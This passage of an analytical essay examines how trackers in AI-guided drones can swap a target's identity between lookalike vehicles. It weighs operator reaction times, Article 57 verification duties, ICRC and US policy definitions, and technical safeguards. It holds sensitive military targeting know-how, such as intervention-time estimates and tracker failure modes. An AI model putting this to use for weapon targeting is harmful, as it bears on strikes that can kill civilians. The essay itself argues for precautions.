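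### Showing the operator more

Better displays can help with related tasks. In *Augmented Visual Feedback*, novices looked for conflicts with or without a visual aid. The aid helped them find conflicts faster and more accurately, and reduced their average workload rating from 4.56 to 1.53 on a ten-point scale. But in the submarine simulation described in *Training SONAR spatial interpretation using virtual reality*, guide lines made people less aware of the overall situation, even though they helped them judge how close other vessels would come.

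For animated displays, Jiang, Matuk and colleagues recommend techniques like highlighting the relevant objects and showing a trail of where each has been. A trail behind each truck would help an operator see which one had overtaken the other, as long as the tracker had followed them correctly. After an identity transfer, the trail for 41 would join A's path before the bridge to B's path after it, and the operator would see one continuous journey.

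A display could also show identity confidence as a separate number. The experiment by Kahn and colleagues offers some indirect evidence on whether people would use it. They told some participants that the adviser had been extensively tested for the task and others that it was still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases with the tested adviser and 4.6 percent with the other, while the public's rate barely differed. Trained people may respond to a stated level of confidence. The study can't show whether this improved decisions, because the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, regardless of how they described the adviser. They also described the adviser's reliability in general, whereas an operator needs to know how reliable one particular match is.

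An identity-confidence display would be only as reliable as the tracker's estimate. In the bridge example where the trucks changed speed out of sight, the software gave the wrong pairing a probability of 93.5 percent, so the operator would have seen the wrong identity displayed as almost certain. The display would be more useful when the tracker rates two pairings as about equally likely.

Warnings could also come from sudden changes inside the tracker, like those Inoue and colleagues measured just before switches. A warning could stay on the screen after the switch, so nobody would have to catch it within a tenth of a second. But frequent false alarms would make the warnings less useful. Smith and colleagues cite a simulated drone task in which people responded more slowly and less accurately to alerts when many of them were false.

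None of these experiments swapped two track numbers on a supervisor's screen and measured how many people noticed, or how long they took.

### Fifteen seconds, or nine, or none

During an attack, the supervisor has to notice the switch soon enough to stop the weapon. A supervised autonomous weapon continues unless somebody overrides it, so if the supervisor is still unsure, the attack goes ahead.

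Kyiv Post reports that a guidance module made by TAF Drones, a Ukrainian company, can track a stationary target from up to 500 meters away at drone speeds of up to 120 kilometers per hour. At that distance and speed, the drone reaches the target in 15 seconds. For moving targets, the limits are 150 meters and 60 kilometers per hour, but the article doesn't make clear whether that is the drone's speed or the target's. If the drone closes the 150 meters at 60 kilometers per hour, the approach takes 9 seconds. If 60 is the target's speed and the drone flies at 120, the approach takes 9 seconds when the target is driving away and 3 when it is driving toward the drone.

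The table estimates how much of this time an intervention would use. The video delay is the lower of the two figures CSIS reported for difficult conditions in Ukraine. The other values are assumptions.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| The video reaches the operator | 2 |
| The operator notices the switch | 3 |
| The operator decides to stop the attack | 2 |
| The command reaches the drone | 0.5 |
| The drone turns away | 1 |
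| Total | 8.5 |

The operator can stop the attack only if the switch happens at least 8.5 seconds before impact. In a 15-second approach, that means within the first 6.5 seconds, so the operator could prevent 43 percent of wrong strikes if a switch is equally likely at any moment. In a 9-second approach, it means within the first half second, which lowers the share to about 6 percent. In a 3-second approach, the operator could prevent none. Cutting the video delay to 0.2 seconds would raise the share to 55 percent in the 15-second approach and 26 percent in the 9-second approach.

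These estimates are based on the operator noticing every switch within three seconds, which may be optimistic. The novices in *Augmented Visual Feedback* had ten seconds to find a conflict, knew what they were looking for, and had a visual aid that was always right, but they still missed 6.6 percent.

Locking on from farther away gives the operator more time. At 120 kilometers per hour, a drone that locks on at 2,000 meters, the range of NORDA's newer module, takes 60 seconds to arrive. That would leave 51.5 seconds in which the operator could still catch a switch.

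A supervisor needs a working link to notice a switch and respond to it. TAF Drones designed its module to take over when jamming cuts communication, which leaves the supervisor no time to intervene. Kyiv Post reports that the module can abort a mission in flight, but an operator can't order this without a link. Drones controlled through a fiber-optic cable are immune to jamming, so their operators can still intervene, but the cable can lead enemy troops to the operators.

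Surveillance gives the operator much more time, but the evidence of a switch may be visible only briefly. An operator who misses the moment when one truck overtakes the other will then see a pickup driving normally, perhaps for hours.

### What the operator knows and the tracker doesn't

One reply is that people have knowledge of the situation that a tracker lacks. The operator might know, for example, that a motorcycle has escorted truck A all morning. If the motorcycle follows track 42 after the bridge, the operator may suspect a switch that a tracker comparing only position and appearance will not detect.

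Research on automation bias gives this reply some support. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies showing such bias used paid online participants who knew little about the task and had no stake in it. Three studies in which experts did realistic work found much weaker evidence of bias, and four others with experts and suitable tasks found none. Experiments on the general public may therefore overstate how biased trained crews are. But people usually need feedback to develop expertise, and an operator who misses an identity transfer may never find out.

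Context also has to distinguish one truck from the other. Suppose the operator is 90 percent confident after the bridge that 41 is still truck A, and then sees the motorcycle following 42. If the motorcycle is ten times as likely to follow 42 when 42 is truck A, the odds that 41 is truck A fall from 9:1 to 0.9:1, or about 47 percent. The operator now has good reason to stop the strike. Knowing that local fighters often drive white pickups wouldn't change the odds, because it applies equally to both trucks.

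The supervisor must also have this knowledge at the right moment. It can't help if an analyst noticed the motorcycle but didn't mention it, or if the operator who saw it has gone off shift. The supervisor must also be willing to treat the knowledge as evidence against the current match. In Kabul, eight hours of context only made the team more certain of the wrong match. An operator who is equally certain about track 41 might decide that the escort has gone home.

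Context is most useful before the weapon is on its way, when the operator can wait to see where each truck goes and who travels with it. The operator may have to watch a truck for minutes to learn anything from its route, and a final approach of nine seconds is far too short for that.

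## What law and weapons policy require when the target may have changed

If nobody can stop a strike on the wrong truck in its last nine seconds, most legal precautions have to be taken earlier. The main ones are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. An object roughly meets that definition if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but Sari describes the duty to verify as customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

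Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Neither duty is tied to the particular truck that an operator approved. Suppose track 41 moves from truck A, which carries the mortar, to a second truck carrying enemy ammunition. The strike hits a military objective, although nobody authorized an attack on that truck. But the team's checks and its estimate of civilian harm were for truck A. The team may have seen two armed men get into A, while the driver of the second truck has his family in the back. Sari points out that nobody can weigh civilian harm against military advantage without knowing the nature, function, location and surroundings of the actual target.

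During the treaty negotiations, Switzerland and Austria argued that these duties could realistically apply only to senior commanders. According to Sari, most states now apply them more widely. The British military manual applies them to everyone from commanders-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative, as long as the person has some discretion over how to carry out the attack. A drone operator who can turn the drone away has that discretion, but loses it when jamming cuts the link.

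### A duty to do what is feasible

One version of the Red Cross's 1973 draft set a stricter rule, requiring attackers to "ensure" that they had duly identified their targets as military objectives. The United Kingdom objected that this absolute obligation was unrealistic, and Belgium distinguished between a duty to use certain means and a duty to achieve a result. The final text requires only what is feasible, meaning what is practically possible given both humanitarian and military considerations. According to Sari, the military considerations include the risk to the attacker's own forces and competing demands for surveillance aircraft.

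Lawyers call this a duty of conduct. A strike on truck B therefore doesn't prove that anyone broke the rule. Whether someone did depends on what the team could have done after the bridge. If a second drone overhead could have checked the tailgate for truck A's dent within half a minute, the team would find it hard to defend not looking. Not looking would be easier to defend if the team had only one drone and the mortar crew seemed about to fire on a crowded market.

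### How certain the attacker must be

States also differ on how much doubt may remain. The table lists the standards Sari found in military manuals and in the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol.

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| Red Cross commentary | Seek more information even if there is only slight doubt |
| French and Spanish manuals | Reasonable certainty |
| Norwegian manual | More likely than not |
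| British manual | Hold back if there is substantial doubt |
| U.S. manual | An honest belief in good faith, based on more than speculation |

Sari reports that many experts reject the commentary's standard as unrealistic, because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Sari also doubts that any fixed threshold makes sense, since the certainty required should depend on the military advantage at stake and the harm a mistake would cause.

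These standards allow very different amounts of doubt about identity. If an attacker starts out certain that 41 is truck A, and each crossing with an identical truck carries a 10 percent chance of a swap, confidence falls to 55 percent after ten crossings but always stays above half. A more-likely-than-not standard, applied literally, would therefore allow a strike after any number of crossings. Reasonable certainty has no official number, but few people would say that 55 percent meets it.

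Doubt about identity adds to doubt about the original target. Suppose the team was 90 percent sure that the tube in truck A was a mortar, and truck B is certainly civilian. After ten crossings, the chance that 41 is a lawful target is $0.9 \times 0.554$, or just under 50 percent, so the strike would fail even the Norwegian standard. A team that considered each doubt separately could miss this, because 90 percent and 55.4 percent are both above half.

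### The four parts of verification

Sari divides verification into four tasks. The attacker gathers information about a possible target, assesses how reliable that information is, decides whether the target is legally a military objective (legal characterization), and confirms that the force will be directed at that same object (individuation). The table applies these tasks to the two trucks.

| Part of verification | For truck A before the bridge | After 41 moves to truck B |
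|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The operator watched men load a mortar | True of A, but not of B |
| Reliability assessment | The video was clear | Still sound |
| Legal characterization | A truck carrying an enemy mortar is a military objective | Still correct for A |
| Individuation | The truck in box 41 is A | False |

The only failure is in telling one truck from another. A lawyer who reviewed the file on truck A would find good evidence and a correct legal conclusion, but no sign that the weapon was following a different truck.

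The fourth part matters legally because, in Sari's reading, attackers have a duty to verify the specific object they will hit. Deciding that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't establish that the object on a sensor is a launcher, since it might be a lorry. The treaty refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and a 1958 draft required both that targets be military objectives and that attackers duly identify them.

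Courts have also examined the specific target of an attack. In a case about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, an international tribunal found no credible intelligence about the specific target. In a case about attacks around Sarajevo, appeal judges refused to decide lawfulness by the general character of an area. Israel's Supreme Court required thoroughly verified information about the identity and activity of each civilian the army accused of taking part in hostilities.

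The duty to verify a target lasts until the attack begins, so a single check at the planning stage isn't enough. Sari explains that the drafters dealt separately with those who launch an attack because earlier observations might be wrong or circumstances might have changed. The Danish and Norwegian manuals state that putting a target on an approved list doesn't complete verification. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective when the formation moves elsewhere.

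If a weapon's lock moves to another object during its final approach, the attack has already begun, so the more important duty is to cancel it.

### How tracking keeps the identification valid

In a planned attack, headquarters approves a target as described in its file, sometimes weeks before the strike. Positive identification then matches the file to an actual object just before the attack. Sari argues that for targets that appear at short notice, tracking does this continuously from the moment the team fixes the target, so the team's singling out of that particular object remains valid until the engagement.

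Data association therefore has legal importance. When the tracker at the bridge applied one of two possible pairings of trucks and numbers, it performed part of the verification that the strike's lawfulness depended on. If the pairing is wrong, what the team established about truck A no longer supports an attack on the truck numbered 41.

Sari quotes NATO, which defines positive identification as recognition, based on observing and analyzing a target's characteristics, that gives "reasonable certainty that a functionally and geospatially defined entity" is a valid military objective. An operator could meet this definition without noticing a swap. After the bridge, the tracker can locate truck B to within a meter, and 41 is labeled as a truck carrying a mortar. The operator may then be reasonably certain that truck B is a valid objective, even though the mortar was seen in a different white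 pickup.

Merel Ekelhof, a scholar whom Sari cites, points out that a crew may formally establish positive identification from a single intelligence source that doesn't show whether the object is a lawful target. The French manual requires positive identification twice, during target analysis and again before any engagement. The second check can catch an identity switch only if it uses something other than the track's label.

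The U.S. manual addresses identity more directly, requiring attackers to confirm that the person or object they are about to attack is the intended target.

Norway's manual comes closest to a rule for interrupted tracking. According to Sari, a force that loses sight of a person it plans to attack, or comes to doubt his location for another reason, must identify him again. This rule is useful because losing sight of the target triggers a new check even if nobody suspects a swap. If it also applied to vehicles, the force would have to identify the truck again after a few seconds out of sight under the bridge.

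The rule has limits even for people. Two men in similar clothes can meet and separate in full view of the camera, so the tracker may swap their numbers without anyone losing sight of either man. A new identification is also worthless if the operator only rereads the number on the screen. Once a drone loses its video link, nobody can see the target to identify it again.

### When any matching target will do

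An identity switch matters less when the weapon can detect the feature that makes an object a lawful target. Sari discusses the Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives at any radar whose signal matches its library of enemy air-defense radars. If it switched from one hostile radar to another, the second would also match. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack. Because the Harpy strikes as soon as it confirms a match, it doesn't need to keep track of which radar is which.

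Sari's other example is modeled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognizes targets from camera images. Sari imagines a version that searches an area for several kinds of military vehicle, chooses one of those it finds and tracks it until impact. This version relies on visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones, and its track can move to something else before impact.

Truck A is harder still, because the tarpaulin hides the mortar that makes it a lawful target.

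### What the ICRC wants settled before launch

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes the law of armed conflict. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* covers weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. Users of such a weapon don't know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. The ICRC concludes that before activating the weapon, they must assess every possible strike across the whole area and period in which it will be active, and allow for foreseeable changes.

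Such an assessment is realistic only under tight limits. The ICRC wants states to restrict how long these weapons operate, over what area and how often they strike, and to allow them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and would allow the others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. In the paper's example, which is much like that of the two pickups, a weapon that targets utility trucks used by enemy soldiers could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

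These limits would make identity switches less dangerous, because if every object that could trigger the weapon is a lawful target, a switch from one to another doesn't direct the weapon at a civilian truck. But they would also prevent commanders from sending an autonomous weapon after truck A, because a pickup is a civilian vehicle that becomes a military objective only through its use.

But a commander could still send a drone that an operator has locked onto truck A. The ICRC states that autonomy in "locking on" to a target somebody has already defined doesn't by itself make a weapon autonomous, and it leaves such weapons out of its analysis. The ICRC paper's strict conditions therefore don't cover a weapon whose lock can drift from the approved truck to its neighbor, though the ordinary duties under Article 57 still apply.

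Sari disagrees with the ICRC about who may perform verification. The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and can't delegate this to a machine. Sari replies that if the weapon chooses the particular target after launch, a person has no particular target to check beforehand. The target then has to be singled out later, when only the weapon is present to do it. If people had to perform every legal part of verification, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, which the ICRC doesn't claim.

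Sari instead proposes judging how well a machine performs each of the four parts. On this view, Article 57 does not reserve the work for people, although the obligation remains theirs. Other things being equal, people must verify a target themselves if they can feasibly do so with more confidence than a machine. But if waiting for them would destroy the military advantage, a sufficiently capable machine may do all four parts.

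The ICRC could answer that its limits remove the need to tell individual targets apart, because they aim to ensure in advance that every possible target is lawful. That answer works best for a radar or a warship on its own, but it doesn't help with truck A, where the case for attacking depends on which truck it is. Sari's approach covers truck A only if somebody can show that the tracker distinguishes between the two pickups, and ordinary test scores for trackers don't show that.

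### To whom an error must become apparent

Attackers must cancel an attack if an error "becomes apparent", but the rule doesn't specify to whom. Suppose a drone has lost its link to its operator and is now following truck B instead of the authorized target. Its software compares the new images with the stored ones, and the similarity score drops from 0.9 to 0.6. The drone keeps following truck B because its designers set it to continue as long as the score stays above 0.5, and with the link down, no human sees the drop.

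If the duty to cancel an attack applies only when an error becomes apparent to a person, nobody violates it when the error goes unnoticed. That reading could reward a force for buying weapons that give their operators less information. The ICRC addresses this risk by setting requirements for the design of autonomous weapons. Users should be able to monitor the attack and switch the weapon off in time, and weapons that don't allow this should destroy or disable themselves when they no longer serve their purpose.

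The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse a failure to take precautions that another available weapon would have allowed. If the same reasoning applies to weapons that lock onto a target, a unit that could have used a drone controlled by fiber-optic cable may have to explain why it used one that jamming would cut off from its operator.

On another reading, an error is apparent if the machine's data contain evidence of it. The drone would then have attacked despite such evidence, because it had recorded a drop in similarity. But a drop is weak evidence, since a shadow or a new camera angle can cause one. A rule that treated every drop as an apparent error would stop many attacks on the right truck.

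Sari's argument about doubt suggests a better solution. Under the protocol, attackers who are in doubt must treat people, and objects normally used for civilian purposes, as civilian. Sari argues that a machine applies this presumption when it holds its fire below a set confidence level, and that the level must be one a reasonable commander could accept. The same reasoning can extend to canceling an attack. By choosing 0.5, the designers and commanders decided in advance which warnings would stop the drone, so they should have to justify that choice.

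In the earlier bridge example, the tracker gave the wrong pairing a probability of 93.5 percent, so even its own output showed no sign of an error. The duty to cancel can't help when neither the person nor the software detects any sign of an error, but the duty to take feasible precautions beforehand still applies. Those precautions could include testing the tracker with lookalike trucks or requiring a fresh check after every gap.

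Sometimes someone who isn't in charge of the attack notices the error. The captain of the USS Sides correctly judged that the Vincennes was tracking an airliner, but didn't pass this on. The ICRC expects commanders to use information from all sources reasonably available to them, and to keep collecting it during the attack as far as feasible. If an analyst watching a second drone's video has seen the targeted truck change places with another, the commander may be at fault for having no way to hear about it.

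### Responsibility for a reasonable mistake

The law allows for honest mistakes by attackers. Appeal judges set out a test for this in the case of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader. As Sari summarizes it, the test is whether an attacker could reasonably have believed, in the circumstances and with the information available, that the object was contributing effectively to military action.

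An operator who authorized a strike on 41, saw an unbroken track and received no warning could probably meet that test. An operator who knew that two identical trucks had gone under the bridge together would find it harder to meet. A criminal conviction for attacking civilians would also require proof of a guilty state of mind. Someone who honestly believed that 41 was truck A is unlikely to have had one. Even much longer errors may not break the law. The Air Force inspector general found no violation in the Kabul strike, where the team had followed the wrong car for eight hours.

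What is reasonable also depends on experience. The first swap may surprise everybody, but a commander whose own tests show a swap at one crossing in ten can't treat the next one as a surprise, and has a reason to require another check of the target after each crossing.

The result can depend on which information counts. Investigators judged the captain of the Vincennes largely by what his subordinates had told him, but the captain of the Gettysburg by everything available to him. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that commanders decide on the basis of information from all sources reasonably available at the time. If a tracker recorded that two pairings were almost equally likely but didn't display this, a court might have to decide whether that record was reasonably available.

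Even if the operator acted reasonably, others may be responsible, including the commander who chose the weapon and the officials who accepted it without adequate tests. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia concluded that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly. Kimberley Trapp, an international lawyer whom Sari cites, argues that states must develop information-gathering capabilities in line with their resources. On that view, a state could fail in its duty by fielding a tracker it never tested on lookalikes, even if its operators acted reasonably.

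### Two definitions that depend on the tracker

Weapons policy adds requirements, some of which apply only if a weapon counts as autonomous. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank.

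A group of government experts at the United Nations in Geneva has been working on a similar distinction. It meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Sari quotes the group's draft of 5 June 2026, which describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. The draft excludes a system if the people behind the attack have themselves chosen the particular target or group it will engage.

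Both definitions assume that the weapon keeps tracking the object originally selected. If an operator selects truck A, the weapon is semi-autonomous under the directive and falls outside the UN text. Neither definition specifies what follows if the weapon is chasing truck B ten seconds later.

The directive comes closest to addressing a changed target in its definition of semi-autonomous weapons. The definition includes homing weapons that lock on after launch, if operators rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. This wording allows for the seeker sometimes finding the wrong object, and it covers only the moment the seeker switches on. If truck A is alone in view at that moment and truck B drives in two seconds later, the operators have still done what the definition describes.

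In the United States, the classification affects which approvals a weapon needs. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this in urgent cases. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need that approval. Both kinds must go through realistic testing and legal review, and their designers must reduce the risk of unintended engagements to acceptable levels.

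The directive also requires both kinds to complete an attack within time, area and other limits that match the operator's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or request more input from the operator. That would help if the weapon detected that it had lost truck A. But a weapon that has switched to truck B without detecting the change may still be within its time and area limits, so nothing would trigger a request.

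The 2012 version covered one such case by prohibiting attacks on unselected targets after a loss of communications. The Department of Defense left that rule out of the 2023 version.

### An autonomous weapon or a malfunction

The argument for treating a switched weapon as autonomous starts from the fact that no person chose truck B as the target. Software matched B to the stored record of A and guided the weapon to it. In a background paper, the chair of the UN group listed "simply recognizing the intended specific target" as one kind of identification. A homing weapon does this every time it compares the scene with its stored image, and in this case the result determined which truck was hit.

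The argument is stronger for weapons with rules for finding a lost target. Sari explains that selection requires several candidates, criteria for telling them apart and a decision to prefer one. A tracker that loses truck A, ranks the vehicles coming out from under the bridge and accepts the best match meets all three requirements. If it accepts any white pickup near the predicted position, its target has in practice become a type of vehicle in an area. Under the U.S. directive, a type of target doesn't count as an operator's selection.

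The opposing view is that the weapon was meant to follow a human choice and failed. It never compared trucks A and B to choose the better target. The directive supports this reading. It defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't intend to target, and it lists decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure. A strike on truck B after a swap fits these definitions well.

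Classifying weapons by results would also be impractical, because a military has to review a weapon before it can see what the weapon hits. Any homing missile can lock onto the wrong object, as British accounts say the Exocets did when they hit the Atlantic Conveyor, so a definition based on results could cover every such missile. In March 2026, some delegations raised the related concern that the draft could extend to existing fire-and-forget and homing missiles, which forces can use lawfully.

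The wording of the UN text also favors the malfunction view. In 2019 the experts described autonomy in identifying, selecting "or" engaging a target, so a weapon whose only autonomous function was identifying its target might have qualified. The 2026 draft joins the functions with "and", so supporters of the malfunction view can argue that the weapon misidentified truck B but never selected it.

A definition based on intention also has a weakness, because a manufacturer can intend a weapon to follow one truck and still build one that often switches to another. If the weapon is programmed to recover a lost target by following the nearest similar object, such switches are a foreseeable result of the design. It seems more sensible to classify a weapon by what its design allows it to do after losing its target. If it breaks off the attack or waits for an operator, a rare unnoticed switch is a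 malfunction. If it searches for a replacement and attacks without an operator's approval, it is selecting targets from that point on, whatever its manufacturer intended.

Sari draws a similar distinction. He no longer treats a missile as merely hitting a preselected target if operators widen its settings so that it may attack any member of a class in a search area. The setting can also change after a weapon is built. Rafael, which makes the SPICE-250, has said that the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether the bomb may attack something else if it can't find its assigned target.

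The label affects how closely officials examine the weapon before use, but not whether the strike was lawful. Article 57 applies to autonomous and human-directed weapons alike, and the June draft affirms that people and states can't transfer responsibility to machines.

### Rules that are still changing

In a June 2026 security memo, President Trump ordered an update of the U.S. directive (Constantin, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, 2026). The following month, Just Security argued that the definitions needed an update but not an overhaul. A Senate panel approved rules on military AI and autonomous weapons, though its approval doesn't make them law (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). It isn't clear whether the Pentagon has completed the update; Sari was still citing the 2023 directive in August.

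The UN definition isn't binding either. At the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, most member countries wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays The Guardian's reporting, says an all-night session ended on 21 November without overcoming Russia's objections.

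Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The conference instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. Work on the text will continue until 2028, and the experts will recommend whether it should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

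The experts can therefore still change the June wording. Before the conference, the ICRC urged them in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) to restore a provision from earlier drafts that limited autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. It also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people. If the experts adopted both proposals but kept the June exclusion, a drone that an operator had locked onto truck A would remain outside the new rules, even if it could lose A under a bridge and start following truck B.

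## Safeguards that renew or withdraw authorization when identity is in doubt

Law and policy largely leave armed forces to decide which events should suspend permission to strike truck A and what should restore it. The forces can make these decisions before launch and build many of them into software. The table lists seven possible safeguards.

| Safeguard | Trigger | Effect | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
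| Lapse of authorization | The target is hidden, passes close to a similar object or changes sensors | Suspends permission until a new check | Operators renew by habit |
| Check against a stored image | An authorization lapses | Compares the object with pictures from the time of approval | A lookalike matches equally well |
| Identity-confidence threshold | The estimate falls below a set level | Blocks the strike | The tracker is confident and wrong |
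| Abort or diversion | The weapon loses its lock | Ends the attack or steers to an empty spot | The lock moves to truck B, so the weapon never registers a loss |
| Limits on area and time | The weapon reaches a boundary or deadline | Ends the attack | Truck B is within the limits |
| No reuse of track numbers | The system drops a number | Keeps it out of use during the engagement | A number in use moves from A to B |
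| Confirmation at handover | A new operator takes control | Both operators describe the target | Both rely on the same wrong label |

### When permission should lapse

The simplest rule suspends an authorization once the target has been out of sight for a set time. A tracker's limit on how long it keeps a hidden object's number can have the same effect, even though engineers chose that limit for other reasons. In tests by Chou and colleagues, a vehicle got a new number after being hidden for 50 frames, which would have ended an authorization tied to the old number.

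Tests can show where to set the limit on gaps in tracking. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) measured how well robots that handle objects find the right one again after losing sight of it. One type of robot succeeded more than 95 percent of the time after gaps of up to 2.4 seconds, and another did so after gaps of up to 4 seconds. After 8 seconds, the second type succeeded about two-thirds of the time. These figures don't carry over to tracking trucks, but a commander could use similar measurements for a drone to decide how long a gap to accept.

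A time limit on gaps in tracking should also account for other vehicles on the road. Two seconds may be too long if an identical truck is in the next lane. If the lookalike is 30 meters away and the trucks' speeds can differ by at most 5 meters per second, they can't draw level in less than 6 seconds, so the software could allow a gap in tracking of that length. It would need a stricter rule for places where another truck might already be parked out of view, such as under a bridge.

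Other triggers can come from the tracker. *EdgeDAM* (2026), a tracker for mobile devices, starts a new search when the match becomes weak, the box jumps too far between frames, or two confident detections overlap the target's last position. A weapon could suspend its authorization under the same conditions, so that finding a truck again wouldn't by itself restore permission to hit it.

### Comparing the target with a stored picture

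According to *Tracking the Unseen* (2026), the target's appearance before it disappeared is the only reliable cue for recognizing it after a long gap. The reference image should date from the authorization and never change, because a tracker that keeps updating its template may end up comparing the wrong object with itself. Software that does update its template can at least pause when objects overlap, as Ju and colleagues' tracker does when another bounding box covers more than 30 percent of the tracked object's box.

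Software can make the comparison quickly. *STORM* (2025) describes a check that restarts the system's search if a compatibility score stays low. Its developers tested it on deliberately mismatched pictures, including swapped objects. The check added about 14 milliseconds to each pass of the tracking loop, which is fast enough even for a final approach. It should catch a lock that has moved from a truck to a bus, but it would probably miss a switch between two clean pickups of the same model.

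Sending the images to a person doesn't always settle whether the tracker is still following the authorized target. Videnović and colleagues show their tracker losing a white rabbit against an avalanche, and note that such cases are very hard for human observers too. Operators therefore need to be able to answer "can't tell", and that answer should leave the authorization suspended.

### Choosing a confidence threshold

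If each crossing carries a 10 percent chance of a swap, a 95 percent confidence threshold would require a new check after every crossing, while an 80 percent threshold would require one after every third crossing.

The right level depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that hitting the wrong truck does $h$ times as much harm as hitting the right one does good, and that an aborted attack does neither. With identity confidence $p$, continuing is worthwhile only if $p > h(1-p)$, or

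$$p > \frac{h}{1+h}$$

This gives a threshold of 80 percent if $h$ is 4 and 95 percent if $h$ is 19. The formula can guide the choice of threshold, but it is not a legal test, and it works only if the confidence estimate is sound. At the bridge, the software gave the wrong pairing a probability of 93.5 percent, so a 90 percent threshold would have let the strike on truck B go ahead.

### Ending an attack or limiting its reach

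A weapon that loses its lock could climb away, circle, or dive into a spot the operator chose beforehand. That spot must still be empty when the weapon arrives. Crews faced this kind of decision long before AI-guided drones. The revision that replaced the 2009 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-09.3*, the American doctrine for air strikes close to friendly troops, added a discussion of aborting after launch.

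Limits on area and time reduce the chance that a lookalike appears. Suppose similar pickups pass at random, once every ten minutes on average. The chance of meeting one is about 2.5 percent during a 15-second approach and 9.5 percent during a 60-second one. Locking on from farther away lengthens the approach, which gives the operator more time to catch a switch but also makes one more likely.

### Track numbers and handovers

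A system can attach each authorization to a long internal identifier that it never reuses, and keep the short track number for conversation. A ban on reusing the short numbers would have prevented the confusion over track 4474 that the captain of the Vincennes described, but the ship was already short of numbers and could have run out. The American theater commands, which set the naming procedures for mobile targets, could adopt a rule requiring the longer identifiers.

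Published doctrine also covers spoken confirmation. The Marine Corps' *Aviation Employment Considerations*, a course text for officers, describes "Type 2" control, which applies when the person directing a strike can't see the aircraft or the target as the weapon is released, for example at night or in bad weather. A crew attacking satellite coordinates confirms the target's location. This guards against a wrong coordinate, but it wouldn't distinguish between two moving trucks a few meters apart.

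Drone operators handing over a target need to share more than its location or number. If the target is a truck, the first operator could describe its dent and its place in traffic. The second could then find it and add a detail the first hasn't mentioned, such as a missing hubcap. If the first operator can see that too, they are probably looking at the same vehicle. They should also discuss what has gone wrong so far, including recent crossings with other vehicles. The new shift on the Gettysburg didn't know that the ship's identification system was failing.

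### Software that looks for switches

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *The Detection and Rectification for Identity-Switch Based on the Unfalsified Control*, built a tracker that tries to catch switches after they happen. It saves an object's appearance every five frames and measures how much new pictures differ from older ones. Because a switch changes the picture for good, while a passing obstruction changes it only briefly, the software declares a switch when the variance of these differences stays above a threshold for more than ten frames in a row. In one example, it declared a switch 13 frames after it happened (at frame 53 rather than frame 40), a delay of less than half a second at 30 frames per second.

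The software then looks for the original object and gives it back its number if it looks nearly identical to a picture from before the switch. Otherwise, the software gives a new number to the object it has been following. For a weapon, this turns an identity transfer into a track break. Truck B loses the number 41, and the authorization lapses.

In test videos with 554 switches, the software detected 52 percent, with a reported false-positive rate of 5.3 percent. It corrected 23 percent and renumbered 77 percent, presumably of the switches it had detected, which would mean it corrected about 66, renumbered 220 and missed 268. Huang and colleagues also found that different scenes needed different thresholds, which complicates use on a drone that flies over several kinds of terrain. They point out that the usual switch count rises when software corrects a number, because the correction is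 itself a change. This gives developers who want a good score a reason to leave errors uncorrected.

Another method limits how often the alarm sounds by mistake. Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026), in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, give each frame a tracking-quality score $M_t$ between 0 and 1. The user sets the lowest acceptable expected quality, $\epsilon$. The software starts a running score at $X_0 = 1$ and updates it with every frame:

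$$X_t = X_{t-1}\,\bigl(1+\lambda_t(\epsilon-M_t)\bigr)$$

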